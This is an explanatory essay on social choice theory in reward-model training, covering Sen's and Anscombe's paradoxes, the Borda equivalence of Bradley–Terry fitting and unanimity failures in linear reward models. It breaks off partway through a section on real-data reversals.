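Suppose now that A doesn't want the model to tell B that X isn't fascist, and minds this more than any answer A might get. B wants the model to tell A that X isn't fascist, and cares more about that than about her own answer. We need only outputs 2 and 3, which leaves four states. From best to worst, A ranks them (3, 3), (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), and B ranks them (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3).

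1. A decides A's own answer, and prefers (3, 2) to (2, 2).
2. B decides her own answer, and prefers (2, 2) to (2, 3).
3. Both prefer (2, 3) to (3, 2).

This is Sen's cycle again, with nine states to choose from and no shared answer. More flexible technology wouldn't remove the cycle, because the developers can already produce every combination.

If A and B care less about each other's answers, so that each puts their own answer first and the other's second, (3, 2) becomes the second choice of both. There is no state that both prefer to it, so rights and unanimity are compatible again. But A would still like to change B's answer, and B would like to change A's. Whether these wishes should count is an open question, even though Sen's paradox doesn't arise.

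How often people have such preferences probably varies with the subject. People plausibly care about political statements made to others, since B has a vote and A has to live under the government that B helps to elect. Sen's cycle also requires a stranger preference, in which A would accept an unwelcome answer in order to change B's. Someone who feels immune to a chatbot's influence and thinks that other people aren't might accept that trade, but it loses its appeal in a larger population. Suppose two camps of equal size swap answers, so that X's opponents hear that it isn't fascist and its defenders hear that the matter is complicated. The same number of people hear each statement as before, so a person who cares equally about every other user's answer has given up the one she wanted and gained almost nothing. Plain disagreement therefore seems likelier than Sen's paradox for political statements.

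Stereotypes may be different, because people on both sides can want the same thing for strangers. In an invented example, a million users would each like unfiltered answers, trusting themselves to see through a stereotype, but doubt that others will. Each cares one ten-thousandth as much about any one stranger's answer as about her own. Strangers' answers together therefore matter to her about a hundred times as much as her own, so everyone prefers a model that filters all answers to one that filters none. Yet each user would turn the filter off if she were deciding only about her own answers. A faint concern for each stranger can thus produce Sen's conflict when there are enough strangers.

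Mishra's examples can be read as preferences about one's own answers or about everyone's. A student who doesn't want to encounter racist language has a preference about his own answers, but it extends to a classmate's answers if the classmate reads them aloud. A user who expects the system to avoid stereotypes may mean in her own conversations or in everyone's. Tone is the most likely of the three to be a private matter. A lawyer who wants terse answers has little reason to mind that her neighbour gets chatty ones, although a parent might care how a chatbot speaks to his child.

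### Rights as control over one's own part of the outcome

Many of Sen's critics accept his proof but reject his account of rights. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people fix some features of the world when they exercise their rights, and that rights don't rank social states. A collective ranking, if there is one, applies only to whatever is left to choose. Once Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, society has nothing left to decide. Both would still have preferred x, so Nozick's proposal preserves unanimity only for the choices that remain after people have used their rights.

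Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our intuitive idea of a right and misses important kinds of rights. They propose using game forms instead. A game form lists what each person may do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. In a later paper, Suzumura traces this approach back to Nozick.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose Ann wants her shirt to match Ben's but has to dress before she sees him. She puts on a blue shirt, and he arrives in a white one. She would have preferred that both wore white, a state that differs from the actual one only in her own shirt. On Sen's definition, society has therefore failed to respect her right, but on the game-form definition her right is intact, because she was free to wear either shirt and guessed wrong.

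For A and B, a game-form right could be a setting that lets each choose how the model answers their own political questions. When both are self-regarding, they use it to reach (3, 2) and are content. When both are meddlesome, they also reach (3, 2), and their rights are intact even though both would prefer (2, 3). If the model gives everyone the same answer, this kind of right is impossible, because A can't control what A reads without also controlling what B reads.

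The dispute affects proposals that use rights as a fallback. Reddy's student essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, reports a suggestion by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit that AI systems follow society's preferences where people broadly agree and respect fundamental rights where they don't. Reddy objects that, by Mishra's argument, rights and unanimity still conflict. The Lady Chatterley example shows that they can. If the system applies agreement first, it rules out y. It must then choose z over x to respect Prude's right, so Lewd never gets the book. But Reddy accepts Mishra's argument without questioning it and describes the rights at stake as harmless preferences about one's own affairs. If nobody else has a preference about those affairs, the conflict doesn't occur.

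### Mishra's case for narrow models

Mishra concludes that developers should disclose the voting rule they apply to annotators' judgements, for instance in the model card, a document that describes a model to the public. He also wants them to stop trying to align one model with everybody and instead build a family of models, each aligned with a particular group's preferences or suited to a particular task. A developer could train an agent to avoid racist speech, suitably defined, but shouldn't expect it to be aligned on matters the training never considered, such as gender or nationality. This warning would hold even if all the annotators agreed, because it concerns what the training covers.

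Separate models help people who want different answers to their own prompts. A could use a model that stays neutral about party X, and B could use one that defends it. But Sen's theorem is a poor argument for building separate models. The paradox does not arise when people care only about their own answers and each person gets a separate output. If A objects to what B's model tells B, giving A a different model does not address the objection.

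## A separate vote on every prompt

When one reward model scores the responses to every prompt, a comparison about medicine can shift the scores of answers about law. Suppose instead that training can set the score of each prompt-response pair to any number without changing the others, that developers can give each prompt any distribution over responses, and that they know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each other one. No real system meets these assumptions, but they are the best case for the reply that separate answers leave nothing to aggregate. They make the feasible policies a product set and remove any coupling between prompts.

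### How training ranks the responses to one prompt

Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry training gives the same ranking as a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed it in the eighteenth century. Fix a prompt, and let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that annotators compare. The Borda score of a response y is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a response z drawn from D:

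Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where a draw of y itself counts as a tie worth ½. Training chooses the scores r that minimise the loss

L(r) = − average over y and z of P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting scores put the responses in Borda order.

1. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score r(y) is zero. That derivative is D(y) times the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).
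2. So for every response y that developers draw, Borda(y) equals the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)). In other words, the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y is its actual average win rate.
3. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, and step 2 says that Borda(y) = f(r(y)).
4. Therefore y gets a higher score than y′ exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

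The equation in step 2 goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the ranking result for RLHF. It assumes that developers draw all pairs equally often and adds a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum, because a response that everyone prefers to all the others would need an infinite score.

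*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour is in ten comparisons, five with each of the other colours. The scores and output shares below come from the formulas above, with green's score set to 0 and a base policy that names each colour equally often.

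| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Fitted score | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Share of output at β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Share of output at β = 3 | 71% | 28% | 1% |

Three of the five people rank blue first and the other two rank it last, while all five rank red first or second. Red gets the higher score, and the fitted scores predict that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a failure to respect the majority. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally, as favouring widely acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support.

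The result also depends on decisions unrelated to anyone's taste in colours. If developers draw green less than half as often as each of the other two, blue overtakes red. Blue also wins if they record only the majority's choice for each pair, which Halpern and colleagues say is common practice. Responses are then ranked by how many majority contests they win. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn they have an incentive to do. If blue's three supporters pretended to like green more than red, red would win only 4 comparisons and blue would come first with 6.

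The Borda rule guarantees unanimity at each prompt, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response always gets the higher score. This guarantee can fail once the scores share parameters.

### Why the best policy separates by prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out in full the earlier formula for the best policy (with 1/β where the formula here has β):

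π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute the result into the objective for a single prompt. The objective becomes

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* give the same distribution, so π* is the unique maximizer.

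Since Z(x) sums over responses to prompt x alone, developers can find the best distribution of responses to each prompt separately. If users start sending a prompt twice as often, it gets more weight in the overall objective, but its best distribution stays the same.

Adding the same amount to every score at one prompt cancels out, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, so raising all the scores on medical prompts would not make the policy treat them as more important than crossword clues. Training settles each prompt without weighing gains on one against losses on another, which matters when people care about several prompts.

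### Everyone who sends a prompt shares its answer

The product set in this idealised case has one component for each prompt, not one for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

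Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, the other 20 per cent prefer one that mentions it, and the base policy gives each answer half the time. The score gap is log 4, or about 1.39. After training, the chatbot mentions the grant 20 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 1.5 per cent of the time at β = 3. No other prompt affects these probabilities. As with the request to explain recursion, the probabilities are the same for everyone who sends the prompt, even if they want different answers.

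With three possible responses, a single prompt can also produce a majority cycle. This happens in the earlier question about the colleague who pads his expenses, where the annotators rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so all three have the same Borda score and training gives them the same reward. The best policy is then the base policy, as it would be if the annotators had chosen at random. If the model recommended reporting the colleague 70 per cent of the time before training, it still does afterwards.

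Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who discuss the same kind of cycle, note that chance variation in training would probably put one answer slightly ahead. At β = 10, a lead of only 0.1 over both rivals raises an answer's share from a third to 58 per cent. They propose replacing Borda with a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average when annotators compare a draw from each. This lottery gives each answer to the expenses question a probability of one third. It handles the deadlock less arbitrarily, but it is still a collective choice, because everyone who asks faces the same odds and each annotator would like better odds for their favourite.

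The example also shows that Borda breaks Arrow's independence condition. Suppose C falls to the bottom of all three rankings, so that they become ABC, BAC and ABC. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now wins 5 comparisons and B wins 4, so A ranks above B instead of level with it. The violation occurs at a single prompt, even though the scores at all other prompts can vary freely.

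Cycles may be common when there are many responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) models annotators as ranking responses at random, with better responses more likely to rank near the top. In this model, with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

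Liu and colleagues also find that the chance of one response beating all the others shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. If a good response did beat all the others, a cycle among poor ones would matter little. With three annotators, the chance of such a winner roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples. This result assumes that differences in quality stay within fixed limits, so that even the worst response keeps some minimum chance of beating the best. Real samples include hopeless responses. They also include near-identical good ones, and a cycle among those would do little harm. The theorem therefore probably overstates how often cycles cause trouble.

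### Five annotators and three prompts

Now suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, so no prompt can produce a majority cycle. One user asks for help picking a lock, another for advice on combining medicines, and a third for a violent story. The model can answer each request (Y) or refuse it (N), and five annotators judge what it should do. YYY is the policy of answering all three requests, and NNN is the policy of refusing all three.

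| Annotator | Lock | Medicines | Story | Agrees with YYY on | Agrees with NNN on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 prompt | 2 prompts |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 prompt | 2 prompts |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 prompt | 2 prompts |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 prompts | none |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 prompts | none |

Answering wins on every prompt by 3 votes to 2. But if the annotators count all prompts equally, three of the five prefer NNN to YYY. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses this pattern of votes to introduce Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters disagree with the majority's decisions on most issues. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits the paradox to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

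If the base policy answers each request half the time, training would raise that to 60 per cent at β = 1 and 98 per cent at β = 10. At β = 1, annotators 1, 2 and 3 would each agree with 1.4 of the three responses on average, down from 1.5 before training. These three are a majority of the annotators, and they would rather have kept the base policy.

YYY could still be the right choice. It matches 9 of the 15 judgements in the table, while NNN matches 6, and the two annotators who favour YYY gain more from it than the other three lose. Under the earlier method, which compares policies on one random prompt at a time, YYY wins with 60 per cent of the votes. In a direct vote between the two policies, NNN wins 3 to 2. The results differ even though no annotator cares how the answers fit together.

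Majority voting over whole policies also produces a cycle. Suppose the model starts from NNN and switches to answering the lock question, then the medicine question, then the request for a story. Each change has the support of three of the five annotators, so YNN beats NNN, YYN beats YNN, and YYY beats YYN. But NNN beats YYY in a majority vote.

Each of the eight possible policies loses to at least one other. Baharav and colleagues show that an unbeaten policy must follow the majority on every prompt, because otherwise it would lose to a policy that switches one answer to the majority's side. Only YYY follows the majority on every prompt, and it loses to NNN. With many prompts, even finding out whether an unbeaten policy exists is computationally hard in the worst case.

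This cycle shows that majority voting, which meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are two responses to one prompt, can fail to order the policies made up of those responses. It is not yet an instance of Arrow's theorem, which assumes that annotators can have any ranking of the eight policies. Annotators who count prompts equally can't; one whose favourite is YYY, for example, must put NNN last.

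### When everyone prefers a different policy

Annotators may also care more about some prompts than others. Economists call preferences over several issues separable if each person wants the same decision on an issue however the others are decided. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that with such preferences, a separate vote on each issue can give a result that everyone dislikes.

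Three annotators judge the same three prompts, and their favourite policies are YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means answer and N means refuse. Answering wins each prompt by 2 to 1, so the separate votes produce YYY. Suppose each annotator wants to refuse one prompt because she thinks answering it is dangerous, and that refusal matters to her three times as much as either of the other two prompts. YYY is then worth 1 + 1 = 2 to each annotator, and NNN is worth 3. All three prefer NNN to YYY, so the result violates unanimity.

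The problem remains even when the trained model's responses are random. If the base policy answers and refuses each request equally often, training at β = 1 would raise the chance of answering to two thirds. This would lower the policy's average value from 2.5 to 2.33 for each of the three annotators, so all of them would be better off if nobody had trained the model on their judgements. This loss cannot be detected from the comparisons, because an annotator's choice of a refusal is recorded the same way whether the prompt matters to her a little or more than all the others together.

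Changing the voting rule doesn't help if the rule treats annotators alike and works the same way on every prompt. Each prompt has two votes for answering and one for refusing, so any such rule gives all three prompts the same result, either YYY or NNN. Neither is any annotator's favourite, so each annotator disagrees with the result on at least one prompt, and might care enough about it to prefer the exact opposite policy.

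Özkal-Sanver and Sanver extend this argument to any number of voters when there are at least three issues, and to any even number of voters when there are two issues. With two issues and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule of this kind that always avoids the problem.

If everyone counts all issues equally, as in the five-annotator example, no other set of decisions can be better for everyone than the majority's, because the majority's decisions maximise the total number of agreements. *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* identifies the largest set of separable preferences for which majority voting on each issue is always efficient, and shows that this set becomes a negligible share of all possible separable preferences as the number of issues grows. But that share is a count of possible preferences, and annotators' actual preferences may be concentrated in the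 efficient set.

### How much agreement prevents the paradox

Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majority, averaged across the issues, is at least three quarters of the voters. The paradox requires more than half the voters to each disagree with the majority on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all the individual votes must be on the losing side. With an average majority of at least three quarters, at most a quarter of the votes are on the losing side. In the example with five annotators, the average majority is only 60 per cent.

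*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports Laffond and Lainé's finding that separate votes are also safe when every pair of voters differs on fewer than 41 per cent of the issues. The example doesn't meet this condition, because Annotators 1 and 2 differ on two prompts out of three.

A chatbot could meet the first condition because many of its prompts are routine. If 90 per cent of annotators agree on four fifths of the prompts and 55 per cent agree on the rest, the average majority is 83 per cent, which rules out the paradox when all prompts count equally. Baharav and colleagues extend the three-quarters rule to issues of unequal importance. If annotators gave 70 per cent of the weight to the contested prompts, the weighted average would fall to 65.5 per cent and the rule would no longer exclude the paradox. The paradox is therefore a greater risk when people judge a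 chatbot mainly by its answers to controversial questions.

### What connects the prompts

The lock, medicine and story prompts have no parameters in common and are connected only because the same people care about all three. If each annotator cared about just one prompt, developers could hold a majority vote on each prompt among those who cared about it, and no other policy would beat the resulting policy in a majority vote. Each annotator would compare the two policies only on her own prompt, and wherever they differed, at least half of those who cared about the prompt would prefer the majority's choice.

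So a policy can be a collective object even without coupling, if people care about more than one prompt. Users do something similar to voting on whole policies when they choose between two chatbots, or when a developer asks them whether a permissive version should replace a cautious one. A defender of the reply therefore can't simply accept the point and say that nobody needs to vote on whole policies.

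Voting on each prompt also leaves out some reasonable compromises. YYN agrees with the majority on two of the three prompts, and four of the five annotators prefer it to its opposite, NNY. Baharav and colleagues prove that when voters give the issues the same weights, there is always a policy that sides with the majority on more than half the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents in a vote against its opposite. YYN still loses to YYY, and every policy here loses to some other, but by releasing YYN the developer would avoid a policy that most annotators like less than its opposite.

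A separate vote on every query can't produce YYN, although Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that a single model can carry out such votes. The count is 3 to 2 on each of the three prompts, so the votes don't distinguish the story prompt as the one to refuse. A developer who wants the compromise has to consider the answers on locks and medicines when deciding about the story, even though the model could answer each prompt either way without affecting its answers to the others.

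## One linear reward model for all prompts

The five annotators disagreed about three prompts whose answers developers could set one at a time. A trained reward model doesn't offer that freedom, because the same parameters produce its scores for every prompt. Researchers study this coupling in its simplest form, a linear reward model. It describes each prompt-response pair by a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(x, y), and computes the score

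r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y).

Training adjusts only the parameter vector θ, which is the same for all prompts. Halpern and colleagues relate this to one way of building real reward models. Developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, keep the features the remaining layers compute, and train a new scoring layer on top.

### Two users with different prompts

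Consider again the patient and the client, who can each get a cautious or a frank answer, and suppose that each cares only about their own. The choice between the answers at each prompt depends on their score gap, θ · δ, where δ is the frank answer's features minus the cautious one's. Annotators' choices also depend on δ if their preferences are linear too, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*.

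Suppose there is one feature, frankness, which is 1 for a frank answer and 0 for a cautious one. Then δ = 1 at both prompts and both score gaps equal θ. If the base policy gives each answer half the time, the trained policy is frank with probability σ(βθ) on both the medical and the legal question. In a square with the medical probability along one side and the legal probability along the other, the feasible policies form the diagonal, so a patient who wants caution and a client who wants frankness are in conflict.

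Adding a second feature, which is 1 only for frank answers to legal questions, makes the medical difference (1, 0) and the legal one (1, 1). The gaps are then θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂, which can be any two numbers, so the feasible policies fill the whole square except its edges, which would need infinite scores. With θ = (−3, 6) and β = 1, the patient gets a cautious answer and the client a frank one, each 95 per cent of the time. The new feature works because it depends on both the prompt and the response. A feature that was 1 for every answer to a legal question would have the same value for both answers and cancel out of the difference.

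On the diagonal, majority voting can't produce a cycle, for the same reason as with terse and long explanations. With two features and three prompts it can. Suppose a novelist also asks for feedback on a draft, and the differences between frank and cautious answers are (1, 0) for the patient, (0, 1) for the client and (−1, −1) for the novelist. The three gaps always add up to zero, so more frankness for one person means less for somebody else. All three want frankness. With β = 1, three of the feasible policies give these chances of a frank answer:

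| Policy | θ | Patient | Client | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| B | (0, −1) | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| C | (−1, 1) | 27% | 73% | 50% |

The patient and the client prefer A to B, the patient and the novelist prefer B to C, and the client and the novelist prefer C to A. This is a constructed example, not a published result. It shows that coupling alone can produce a majority cycle among people who have self-regarding preferences and never send the same prompt. Arrow's theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires that each person could rank the three policies in any order, and someone who always wants more frankness can't. Adding a feature to the reward model that separates the novelist's prompt from the other two would end the conflict.

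### What linear social choice assumes

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) named the problem of combining preferences under this restriction "linear social choice". Each annotator has her own parameter vector and ranks responses by the scores it gives them. A rule takes everyone's rankings and must return a ranking that some single θ produces.

The second requirement has no counterpart in Arrow's framework, where a rule may return any ranking. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) illustrate it with three responses whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A negative θ reverses the ranking that a positive θ gives, so only two of the six possible rankings are available. More features allow more rankings. They prove that with d features, every ranking of up to d + 1 responses is possible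 as long as the feature vectors don't line up by coincidence.

The main theorem of Ge and colleagues covers rules that work like ordinary reward-model training. Such a rule picks the θ that minimizes the sum of a penalty ℓ(t) over every annotator and every pair of responses, where t is the score of the response the annotator rejected minus the score of the one she preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss is the case ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). The theorem applies to every convex, nondecreasing penalty that takes a value below ℓ(0). For each such penalty, there are features and annotators such that everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted reward model ranks the other one higher. The proof already uses everyone's complete rankings, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

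### A worked reversal

Suppose the two features are detail and caution. Two thirds of the annotators have the vector (−1, 1.1), so they dislike detail and like caution. The other third have (1.1, −1). Each annotator makes one comparison on each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Difference (detail, caution) | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Share who prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
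| History | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.1 | 1/3 |
| Medicine | (0, 2) | 2.2 | −2 | 2/3 |
| Cooking | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.005 | 0.005 | all |

On the cooking prompt, the first response is slightly more detailed and slightly more cautious. Everyone prefers it, because each group likes one feature a little more than it dislikes the other. The Bradley–Terry loss for the three comparisons is

L(θ) = ⅓ log(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ⅔ log(1 + e^(θ₁)) + ⅔ log(1 + e^(−2θ₂)) + ⅓ log(1 + e^(2θ₂)) + log(1 + e^(−0.05(θ₁ + θ₂))).

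1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives σ(θ₁) = 1/3 + 0.05u and σ(2θ₂) = 2/3 + 0.025u. Here u is the chance that the fitted scores assign to an annotator choosing the second cooking response.
2. The cooking gap is tiny, so u is close to one half. Solving the equations together gives u ≈ 0.503.
3. Then σ(θ₁) ≈ 0.358 and σ(2θ₂) ≈ 0.679, so θ₁ ≈ −0.582 and θ₂ ≈ 0.375.
4. The cooking gap is 0.05 × (−0.582 + 0.375) ≈ −0.010, which is negative.

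The reward model therefore gives the lower score to the response that everyone prefers, and predicts that 49.7 per cent of annotators would choose it. At β = 10, a policy that was equally likely to give either response before training would give the preferred one 47 per cent of the time afterwards.

The reversal comes from the other two prompts. The medicine responses differ by 2 units of caution, so a modest θ₂ is enough to fit a two-thirds majority. The history responses differ by only 1 unit of detail, so θ₁ must be larger in magnitude to fit the same majority. Without the cooking comparison, the fit would be (−0.693, 0.347), which sums to −0.347. Including that comparison raises the sum to −0.207, but the sum would have to reach zero to remove the reversal.

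One suitable θ is the two thirds' vector, (−1, 1.1), which matches the majority's preferences on history and medicine and everyone's on cooking. Training does not produce it because the loss also depends on the size of the gaps. Bringing the cooking gap up to zero would raise the minimum loss from 1.973 to 1.977, about 0.2 per cent. At β = 1, it would raise the chance of a detailed history answer from 36 to 40 per cent and of a cautious medical answer from 68 to 70 per cent.

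The reversal also requires disagreement. If all the annotators had the vector (−1, 1.1), the reward model could fit every comparison by scaling up that vector, and it would rank the cooking pair correctly. The same would be true if they all had the other vector. The scores stay moderate because the annotators disagree about history and medicine.

### Why free scores keep unanimity

If each prompt had its own scores, only the cooking comparison would affect the cooking gap. The history gap would settle at −0.69 and the medicine gap at 0.69, while the cooking gap would grow for as long as training continued. Halpern and colleagues explain the contrast by separating two requirements for each comparison, a correct order and a suitable margin. With separate scores, training can meet both requirements for every pair, which is why Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity in the idealised case where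 it matches the Borda rule. With shared parameters, improving the margin on one pair can put another pair in the wrong order.

The general proof uses the same idea with nearly identical responses. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) retell it with two groups of annotators, with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Three responses have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first group ranks them in that order, and the second group ranks them in reverse. If the first group makes up two thirds of the annotators, the Bradley–Terry fit is about (0.47, 0).

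Add a close copy of each response, with the copy of the third at (−ε, 2ε) for some tiny ε. Both groups prefer this copy to the original by ε. The copies are so close to the originals that θ hardly moves, and the third response's copy gets a fitted score of about −0.47ε, below the original's zero. The published proof handles other penalties in a similar way. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains one incorrect value of θ, but that the theorem still holds after the correction.

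Both versions reverse a pair of responses whose features barely differ. If preferences are linear in the features, nobody gains or loses much from such a reversal. In the worked example, everyone values the better cooking answer only 0.005 more than the worse one, while the differences in the other comparisons are 1 or more. A reversal could matter more if the features miss something. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a dose may hardly change an answer's features and still matter more to annotators than anything else about the answer. Their preferences would then not be linear in those features.

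Unanimity is also rare, and Hollender and Kraiczy remark that it becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. They instead treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, so a reversal means rewarding the response that is both less helpful and more toxic. With human annotators, the theorem matters mainly for what it implies about large majorities. If 95 per cent of annotators had preferred the first cooking response, their comparisons would have pulled θ less strongly towards the right order than unanimous ones, and the reward model would also have ranked that response lower.

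### Rules that respect unanimity

One partial remedy is to record only the majority's choice on each pair, as developers often do. This succeeds in the worked example because the vector (−1, 1.1) agrees with all three majorities and training can scale it up without limit. Ge and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever some θ produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. They also prove that no linear rule that uses only the majorities' choices respects unanimity in every case. Such a rule treats a bare majority the same as complete agreement, so when it has to go against some majority, it may go against a unanimous one.

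Their own rule keeps a record of the unanimous pairs. It starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, and fills the final ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the response with the most wins among those that still allow a complete ranking that some θ can produce and that respects every unanimous preference. Such a ranking always exists, because each annotator's own ranking meets both requirements.

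Arrow's theorem still applies to the rule that Ge and colleagues propose. With at least two features and no three feature vectors on one line, annotators can rank any three responses in all six ways. Every set of three is then a free triple, so the argument that links triples in the theorems on public goods also works here. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence must have a dictator, so their rule has to violate independence. This is an inference from the two bodies of work. If it holds, a linear reward model adds a new difficulty without removing the one that already existed at a single prompt.

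Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep ordinary training and change the data. They liken the total size of the scores to a budget, which disagreement keeps finite. Comparisons that are more frequent, or whose responses differ more, have more influence on how training allocates it. In the worked example, the model ranks the cooking pair correctly if developers collect that comparison a little over two and a half times as often as each of the others, or if its feature difference grows from (0.05, 0.05) to about (0.13, 0.13). If all three differences had length 1, the model would predict that 76 per cent of annotators prefer the better cooking response.

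Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons all have the same length and point in all directions of the feature space equally often. This holds even for pairs that nobody compared, though the model can still go against majorities. Real comparisons won't be spread so evenly. Developers can choose which responses to show, but they can't easily produce responses that differ in every direction of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

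### More flexible reward models

The reversal in the worked example disappears if a third feature is present in the cooking comparison and absent from the other two, because training can then raise the cooking gap without changing the others. If the feature is faint and training penalises large parameters, as it often does, the reversal may remain. The effect of adding a feature suggests that a sufficiently flexible reward model would respect unanimity, and that the theorem depends on linear models being unrealistically rigid.

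Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, for some limit on the size of the parameters. In the polynomial proof, two thirds of the voters care only about the first feature and one third only about the second. They disagree about every pair of responses except one, whose members are nearly identical. Hollender and Kraiczy place the other responses so that a linear function, minus the sum of the two features, fits the disputed pairs as well as any scores could. A more flexible model therefore can't fit those pairs any better, and this function ranks the unanimous pair in the opposite order to the voters.

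For any given reward model, some set of responses is large enough to cause a reversal. It doesn't follow that a fixed set of responses causes a reversal no matter how flexible the model is. The proofs use more responses for more flexible models, such as 112 for polynomials of degree 10 and 1,683 for a network with 10 hidden units. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, they use about 1.5 billion, all in exact positions. Smaller sets might be enough, but the proofs don't show how often ordinary data would have the required arrangement.

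More detailed features may also have a drawback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how far a reward model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any prediction of annotators' choices could achieve, and splits the excess into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that people distinguish but the features don't. The agreement cost comes from comparisons that no set of scores can reproduce, such as majority cycles.

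In their example, three responses to one prompt have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score, so it can't represent the preference between them. A model that uses both features can give each response a different score, but no scores can reproduce the cycle.

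Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second part rises as features are added, provided each larger set of features keeps all the distinctions that a smaller one makes. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often smallest at an intermediate number of features.

Richer features can't raise the lowest attainable total loss, because a reward model with more features can reproduce any scores that a model with fewer could. In the example with three responses, the best scores are equal for all three whether the model uses one feature or both, and the total loss is the same. The extra feature only moves the loss from one part to the other. The intermediate minimum in the experiments therefore probably reflects how the rewards were fitted. This objection is an inference from Dong and colleagues' definitions.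 Their decomposition is still useful because it shows that once the features separate everything, the coupling between prompts is gone and the cycles within each prompt are fully exposed.

### How often reversals occur in real data

Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals in rankings from an experiment on democratic deliberation with a system called the Habermas Machine. For each of 2,710 questions, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. Nasipuri and colleagues drew samples of these questions, turned each question and statement into 768 features with a standard text-embedding model, and fitted linear reward models.

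Nasipuri and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry training with their own algorithm. The algorithm allows each response a small correction to its linear score, and requires the corrected scores to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles permit. It then looks for the θ that keeps down both the total correction and the amount by which the uncorrected scores violate these requirements. Corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed reward model would have to use θ alone. The figures below are for θ alone on samples of 500 questions. In all rows but the last, the researchers first reduced the number of features from 768.

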